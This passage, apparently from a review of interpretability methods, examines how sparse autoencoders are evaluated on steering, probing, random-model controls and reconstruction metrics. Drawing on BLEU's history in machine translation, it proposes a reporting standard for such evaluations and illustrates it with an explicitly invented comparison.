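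Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. A latent in layer 8 of one Gemma model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. High output scores occurred mostly in later layers.

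Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering task on Gemma 2 9B, discarding latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
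| LoRA, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's published score. But their rerun without any filtering accounts for 29 per cent of the total gain in layer 20 and 75 per cent in layer 31. The stricter filter raised the score over that rerun by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31.

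Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. They drew instructions from three datasets instead of one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the responses. The order of averaging may also have raised the score. AxBench combines the three ratings for each response and then averages the results, whereas Arad and colleagues average each rating across responses before combining them. Suppose one response mentions the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's method, both responses score zero, so the average is zero. Under the other method, the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2. Averaging each rating first can never give a lower score than AxBench's method.

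The filter also limits the SAE's average to the concepts whose latents passed, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500. Suppose an SAE scores 0.9 on 100 concepts and 0.1 on the other 400. Its average is 0.26, but a filter that keeps only the first 100 raises it to 0.9 without improving the steering of any concept. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained. In a separate sample from all layers, a minimum output score of 0.01 excluded about 60 per cent of latents. Scoring every method on only the concepts that passed the filter would make the comparison fair.

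Even so, the reply identifies a problem with the benchmark's conclusion. AxBench's score for "SAEs" measures a dictionary together with a rule for choosing latents from it. Within the rerun, the filter nearly doubled the score in layer 20 without changing the dictionary. The low published score is therefore stronger evidence against choosing latents by Neuronpedia's descriptions than against the latents themselves. Wu and colleagues had already attributed some of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic descriptions.

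### Easier concepts and more labels

A later reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), also changes the descriptions. It labels latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent gets the label "baseball" if it fires on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely in other posts. The paper keeps only tags with at least 50 posts, removes latents with output scores below 0.001, and steers with the 50 best matches.

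On several forums, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on Neuronpedia's, which suggests that "baseball" is an easier request than a typical automatic description. The comparison with prompting is more informative because both methods used the same labels. The SAE mostly closed the gap with prompting on the rating for whether the concept was present.

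The two replies differ on how much the output score matters. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. They also tested their selected latents with the original Neuronpedia descriptions, and the latents still steered better than random ones, even without the filter. Their matching procedure therefore seems to find latents that are easier to steer with, as well as to give them better labels.

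*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to select them for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests including them, which would change the selection rule again, from one latent per concept to a group.

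The amount of labelled data also differs between these comparisons. AxBench gave its supervised methods 144 labelled examples and its standard SAE none, though choosing the SAE's steering strength took 70 rated responses per concept. Because Jørgensen and Hansen used whole forums of tagged posts, their result shows that enough labelled text can locate SAE latents that steer well for some concepts, not that an unsupervised SAE can match LoRA.

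### Probing with the same labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained some classifiers on a model's activations and others on SAE latents, using the same labelled examples for both. They tested conditions where they expected the latents to help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test text unlike the training text. Latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain extra information about the concept being classified, but they could make it easier to learn from poor data if one latent already corresponds to that concept.

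The SAE classifiers won on some individual datasets, but that alone is not much evidence for them, because two equally good methods would each win about half the time by chance. Choosing the best method for each dataset after seeing the test scores would also make almost any addition look useful. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the method. Adding SAE classifiers to the options did not consistently improve the results.

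This is a stricter test than SAEBench's sparse probing, which only compares SAEs with one another, so an SAE can rank first there and still offer no advantage over the original activations. However, the negative result applies to classification with known labels, and leaves open whether SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Supervised baselines show whether another method does better on a task, and random baselines show how high a score can be when there is little or nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had Pythia's initial weights. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance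 as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input).

A language model described 100 latents per SAE and was scored on using the descriptions to judge highlighted tokens. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, and explained variance was often similar too. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

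That control suggests this happens because a random transformer still carries information about each token from layer to layer, which lets an SAE learn a latent for a particular word. One latent fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". Both are easy to describe, but the model had learned nothing about papers or trainers. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it.

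Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the models. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires on one word and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. It rose with depth in the trained models and stayed lower in the random ones. The control with new embeddings also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. Only the trained model had latents that both fired on many different words and had accurate descriptions.

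The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. On the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which automated interpretation distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and another in which SAEs found more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs have learned something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

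The experiment also does not test whether the score can rank two SAEs on the same trained model, which is how most papers use it. Karvonen and colleagues defended TPP on the same grounds. An automated interpretation score may correctly show which SAE has latents that are easier to describe, even if many of those latents stand for single words.

### Partly random SAEs on a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. A frozen decoder has fixed random directions, and the encoder trains normally. A frozen encoder has fixed random rows, and only its thresholds and the decoder train. A soft-frozen decoder can train, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial value.

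These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

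According to the paper's summary, its baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on RAVEL's causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

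The baselines also differ in how random they are. A soft-frozen direction can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,v,$$

where $w$ is its random start and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can therefore give the latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper calculates that a soft-frozen latent is extremely unlikely to be able to come within 0.8 of any given feature. That is true, but 0.6 may be enough for an edit to work. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681, and fixing the directions completely lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.56. The small learned part seems to matter.

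Freezing the decoder is a weak control for probing and automated interpretation, because neither uses the decoder and the encoder has still learned from the data. A soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability and a trained one 0.90, but with a frozen encoder only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. The SAE with a frozen encoder also had the lowest single-latent probing scores in the table above. Both metrics are therefore sensitive to whether the encoder was trained, though the gap in probing scores is only about 0.08.

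Half of the RAVEL score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines all scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline failed to train, with zero explained variance and chance-level probing, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The baselines look competitive in these layers mainly because the trained SAEs hardly succeed at the task. Layer 12 is more informative because the trained SAE scores well above 0.5 there.

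The paper also considers the objection that groups of latents may represent features even if single latents don't. Its response is that the best baselines trailed by only 3 to 8 per cent when the classifiers used five latents. But in the table above, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five, which gives the objection some support.

### When a difference counts

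A difference between two SAEs is hard to interpret if a control scores about as high as either of them. The control has to remove whatever the score is supposed to detect. A claim that an SAE has found something the model learned needs a randomly initialised transformer as its control. Scores based on firing need a random encoder, and RAVEL needs an edit that does nothing. AxBench's detection task needs the word counter. Its steering task would benefit from a random direction, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

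A trained SAE's lead over the control also has to exceed the variation between training runs, as in any comparison of two SAEs. For the trained SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, single-latent probing scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03.

Each design also needs its own control, because a change such as a wider dictionary can raise the random score too. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores of two designs and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are those of their controls, the relevant difference is

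$$(S_A - R_A) - (S_B - R_B).$$

Suppose a new design scores 0.74 on probing and an older one 0.72, while their respective controls score 0.72 and 0.69. The new design scores 0.02 higher than the older one, but it beats its control by 0.02, while the older design beats its own by 0.03. The new design's higher score may come from having more latents to choose from. Subtracting the control's score works best when scores are well below their maximum, since a strong control leaves less room for improvement.

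*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen baselines alongside any new design, using the same data and settings and, where possible, several random seeds. It also recommends judging the gap between the design and the baselines separately on each metric instead of giving the design a single pass or fail. Each run took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the controls are practical for SAEs of this size, though they would quadruple the compute needed to train a much larger one.

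## Which metrics carry over between methods and what a comparison should report

Running two methods on the same model, layer and text with the same code removes many of the mismatches in the earlier cases. Whether the scores are comparable still depends on the kinds of method. The table below applies to comparisons that meet these conditions and, when both methods are dictionaries, use the same number of latents and the same L0 (except in the L0 row). In the table, "if" introduces anything else that has to match.

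| Metric | Two SAEs of one type | SAEs with different sparsity mechanisms | SAE and transcoder | Dictionary and supervised direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | Comparable: same target | Comparable: same target | If the target matches: errors then lie in one space | Not defined: one direction rebuilds no activation |
| Loss recovered | Comparable: same vector replaced | Comparable: same vector replaced | If both replace the same vector: damage depends on the site | Not defined: no reconstruction to insert |
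| L0 | Comparable: same count | If the cutoff for tiny values matches: ReLU leaves many | If neither has a skip path: L0 ignores it | Not defined: no latents to count |
| Description length | If the error matches: rougher codes are shorter | If error and precision match: strengths cost bits | If target and error match: the bits then describe one vector | Not defined: no code for the activation |
| Dead latents | If the revival method matches: it can prevent most deaths | If the revival method matches: some designs lack one | If centring also matches: the inputs have different means | Not defined: no dictionary |
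| Redundancy | If live size matches: more latents, more neighbours | If live size matches: more latents, more neighbours | If measured on decoders: encoders read different vectors | Not defined: nothing to duplicate |
| Automated interpretation | Comparable: same kind of latent | If firing rates match: busy latents are harder to describe | If the input matches: it affects when latents fire | Not defined: the label comes first |
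| Probing | Comparable: same task and input | Comparable: same task and input | If the input matches: it may hold more concepts | If the labelled data match: more labels help |
| Intervention scores | If live size matches: equal edits remove unequal shares | If live size matches: equal edits remove unequal shares | If the edited vector matches: effects depend on the site | If concepts and labels match: someone has to pick the latent |
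| Recovery of known features | Comparable: same answer key | Comparable: same answer key | If the target contains the features: the key lists written directions | If only labelled features count: the others have no direction |

A full comparison of an SAE and a transcoder needs two SAEs. FVU and loss recovered require an SAE trained on the MLP's output, the kind Mazur and colleagues used, while probing and automated interpretation require one trained on the MLP's input.

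Even then, one method may have been tuned more carefully. Shi and colleagues note that published rankings of SAEs and transcoders conflict. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, but they did worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B in Google's Gemma Scope release. Both groups say the tuning of the training recipe might explain this.

Seven of the ten metrics are undefined for a single supervised direction, but some of them are defined for a set of supervised directions. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary for a task in which GPT-2 must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Each value of each relevant property has its own direction, which is the average activation for that value minus the overall average. Adding these directions to the overall average reconstructs an activation, so this dictionary has an FVU.

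Probing applies to the widest range of methods, including ordinary neurons, so it can test whether transcoder latents do better than neurons, which a comparison among transcoders alone cannot. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran the 113 tasks of sae-probes on transcoder latents and on neurons, splitting each neuron by the sign of its activation. With one unit per task, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.843 for the latents of one transcoder. The neurons scored higher on 79 tasks and lower on 15. Neurons did at least as well as the transcoder in all nine pairings of model and transcoder.

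Scores for recovering known features can be compared only within one artificial dataset. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs had the higher F1 at both published sparsity levels. But Shi and colleagues report that on simpler data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where every feature fires equally often, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features and Matryoshka 0.03 per cent. The scoring rules also differ. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as recovered if any latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, without the one-to-one matching that the MCC uses.

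### How machine translation handled BLEU

Machine translation had a similar problem with BLEU, its dominant metric, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. The score depends on settings such as how the software splits text into words. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations for 12 language pairs, changing only these settings. Scores for the same language pair differed by about 1.0 point on average between common settings, and by 1.8 points for German to English (31.2 against 33.0). Post notes that such differences are often larger than the gains papers report for new methods.

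Readers could not correct for this because papers often left out the settings. Post tried to identify the settings used in seven influential papers and could not be certain about four of them. An early version of Post's own workflow mistakenly processed the reference translations, which changed scores by half a point.

Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a free program that downloads the standard test sets and splits the words itself, so users never handle the reference translations. It prints the score with a line listing the settings, including the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capital letters and the program's version. Post cited parsing research as an encouraging example, because a shared scoring program had kept results in that field comparable for decades.

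The program made comparable scores easy to produce, but many researchers didn't use it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the program was gaining users but was still far from widely adopted in 2020. Some papers that used it left out the settings line or compared its scores with those from other software. Nearly 40 per cent of papers in 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier work. A later thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), still credits the program with reducing inconsistent reporting.

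The same problem arose with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), Zouhar, Chen and colleagues found that an outdated version of its software gave one English-to-Chinese system a score of 0.911 instead of 0.862. At least 50 of the 417 papers they checked did not specify the COMET model. They released a program that prints the model, software version and numerical precision, much as Post had done for BLEU.

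Interpretability papers can adopt BLEU's settings line but not its fixed test sets. Two BLEU scores with identical settings lines are comparable because the line identifies the test set, but an SAE's score also depends on the model and layer it was trained on. A settings line for dictionaries would also have to include the model and layer, and it would help only for the pairings allowed in the table above.

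### A proposed reporting standard

The following list is a proposal based on the failures in the earlier cases. Each entry would appear beside the scores or in a file released with them.

| Entry | What to state | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and reference point | The equation that the code computes, and what replaces an ablated activation | A line of text |
| Data | Model, layer, text, number of tokens, excluded tokens and any rescaling | A line of text |
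| Dead latents | Threshold and window, with a histogram of all firing rates | One counter per latent, and enough text |
| L0 | The value on the evaluation text, with any cutoff | Almost none |
| Live dictionary size | The number of latents that pass the stated rule | Almost none |
| Redundancy | Encoder, decoder or firing, and the threshold | Comparing all pairs of latents |
| Seeds | The number of training runs and the smallest reliable difference | Extra training runs |
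| Software | Package, version and numerical precision | A line of text |
| Random control | Which part is random, and its score | At least one training run per design |

Several papers already report some of this information. Li reports computing FVU from the first 65,536 activations of the sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rescales activations for training but specifies that it computes FVU in the original units. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its metrics as well as the averages.

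*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) defines dead latents as those that stay silent for a million tokens, and reports none. It also includes a histogram that lets readers apply a different threshold. *Mind the Tail* (2026) defines dead latents as those that fire less often than "a small threshold", which is too vague to reproduce the count.

A comparison should also report what could not be matched. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares its method with seven others, all reimplemented in one codebase. It matched the training tokens and, for the TopK-based methods, the number of active latents. The paper also says that the cross-layer transcoder has extra parameters and explicitly makes no claim to have matched them.

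A comparison should also report numerical precision, because it can change a score without any sign that something is wrong. When Zouhar and colleagues ran COMET with 8-bit numbers, the average score for English-to-German translations rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but COMET's agreement with human judges on which of two systems was better fell from 88.5 to 38.5 per cent.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a paper compares a new SAE with an older TopK SAE. Both have 16,384 latents, and both aim for 64 active latents per token. The paper reports two wins for the new SAE: it explains 82 per cent of the variance instead of 80, and it has 1,000 more live latents. The completed form, with a third column for a later check, might look like this:

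| Entry | Older SAE | New SAE | Older SAE, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Total error over total variance | Same | Same |
| Data | Middle layer of one model; 30 million new tokens, without the first token of each text | Same | Same |
| Dead latents | Silent on all 30 million tokens | Same | Same |
| L0 at evaluation | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| Live dictionary size | 14,900 | 15,900 | 15,000 |
| Latents with a decoder cosine above 0.9 to another | 2% | 2% | 2% |
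| Training seeds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Software | One version, 32-bit | Same | Same |
| Explained variance | 80.0% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Explained variance with a frozen random decoder | 53% | 56% | 56% |

If explained variance has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between training runs, the method that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses for repeated evaluations gives a smallest reliable difference of

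$$2.78 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.45 \text{ points}.$$

The new SAE's 2-point lead is well above the noise. But the form shows that it uses 80 latents per token on the evaluation text, because its BatchTopK threshold lets more latents through on this text than in training. A paper that listed only the training target of 64 would have left this out.

The random control also suggests that the learned directions are not responsible for the new design's lead. With a frozen random decoder, the new design explains 3 points more than the older one, a larger gap than the one between the trained SAEs.

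Retraining the older SAE with 80 active latents raises its explained variance to 82.3 per cent. The new SAE is now 0.3 points behind, which is less than the smallest reliable difference, so it no longer appears to be better at reconstruction.

The new SAE still has its other advantage, with 900 more live latents than the retrained one. This is more than the smallest reliable difference, which is about 230 given a standard deviation of 100 between training runs. If the histograms show that it also has more live latents at other thresholds, the new design does keep more latents alive, although this has not improved its reconstructions.

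### What the entries cost

Most of the entries need only a sentence or a number that the evaluation already produces. The histogram takes little storage, but building it can require a lot of text. Researchers need about 30 million tokens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a latent that fires once in 10 million.

The number of comparisons needed to measure redundancy grows with the square of the dictionary size. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly, but one of 16 million latents has about 128 trillion. For dictionaries that large, researchers could compare a random sample of latents with all the others and report the sample size.

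Training runs take the most compute. The invented comparison needs nine SAEs and one random control for each of the three versions, or 12 runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a figure of about 12 hours per run, so one GPU would take about six days. That is practical for a small model but perhaps not for a dictionary with millions of latents. In that case, a laboratory could measure the variation between seeds on smaller dictionaries and report that it did so, though the variation may differ at full size.

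### What existing guidance covers

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) already recommends much of this in general terms. It recommends that authors report thresholds, datasets, code and intervention details in a fixed format, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. It also recommends documenting random seeds, testing with randomised weights and including negative controls. Barez and colleagues likewise call for standard protocols and criticise papers that omit simple baselines or report only selected examples.

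Other guidance addresses which claims a score can support. *Position* (2026) argues that papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and audits ten papers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* derives five requirements for a good dictionary: it should cover all the relevant concepts, give each latent a single concept, avoid duplicates, have no dead latents and use few latents per input. These requirements help researchers decide what to measure, but two papers can accept all five and still count dead latents differently.

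The proposal adds detail specific to dictionaries. An instruction to report thresholds would cover the cutoff for dead latents but would not prompt an author to remeasure L0 on the evaluation text, which was the entry that mattered in the invented comparison.

### Whether a standard would freeze poor metrics

An agreed standard may keep researchers using a metric after better ones exist, and BLEU shows that this concern is realistic. Of the papers that Marie and colleagues examined, 98.8 per cent reported BLEU and 74.3 per cent used nothing else to judge translation quality. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the same decade, but apart from the papers that proposed them, no translation paper at the main conferences used 89 per cent of these metrics. Marie and colleagues suspect that this was partly because researchers wanted their results to stay comparable with earlier work.

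This can lead to wrong conclusions. In a 2020 competition for Japanese-to-English translation, BLEU put one system 1.1 points ahead of another, while human judges and a newer metric, chrF, ranked the other system first. In the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Rei, Mathur and colleagues (2022) told researchers to stop using BLEU.

The share of papers using BLEU was already about as high in 2010, eight years before Post's program was released, so the program did not cause BLEU's dominance. But it may have helped prolong that dominance. In 2019 and 2020, 82.1 per cent of papers relied on BLEU alone, above the average for the decade, though this could have happened without the program.

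Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake. A standard written in March 2025, when SAEBench's results were new, might well have required SCR and TPP, and the audit advised against both 14 months later. The proposal therefore requires no particular score. Its entries describe how researchers obtained a number, so they also apply to future metrics. sacreBLEU has similarly expanded beyond BLEU to compute chrF and another metric, TER. COMET's history suggests that researchers need to record these details for better metrics too.

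Publishing the trained dictionaries would also help prevent a metric from becoming entrenched. Marie and colleagues point out that researchers who copy a BLEU score usually don't have the translations behind it, so they can't test whether a difference is statistically significant. For the same reason, they can't rescore the older system with a newer metric. With a published dictionary, anyone with access to the model can do both.
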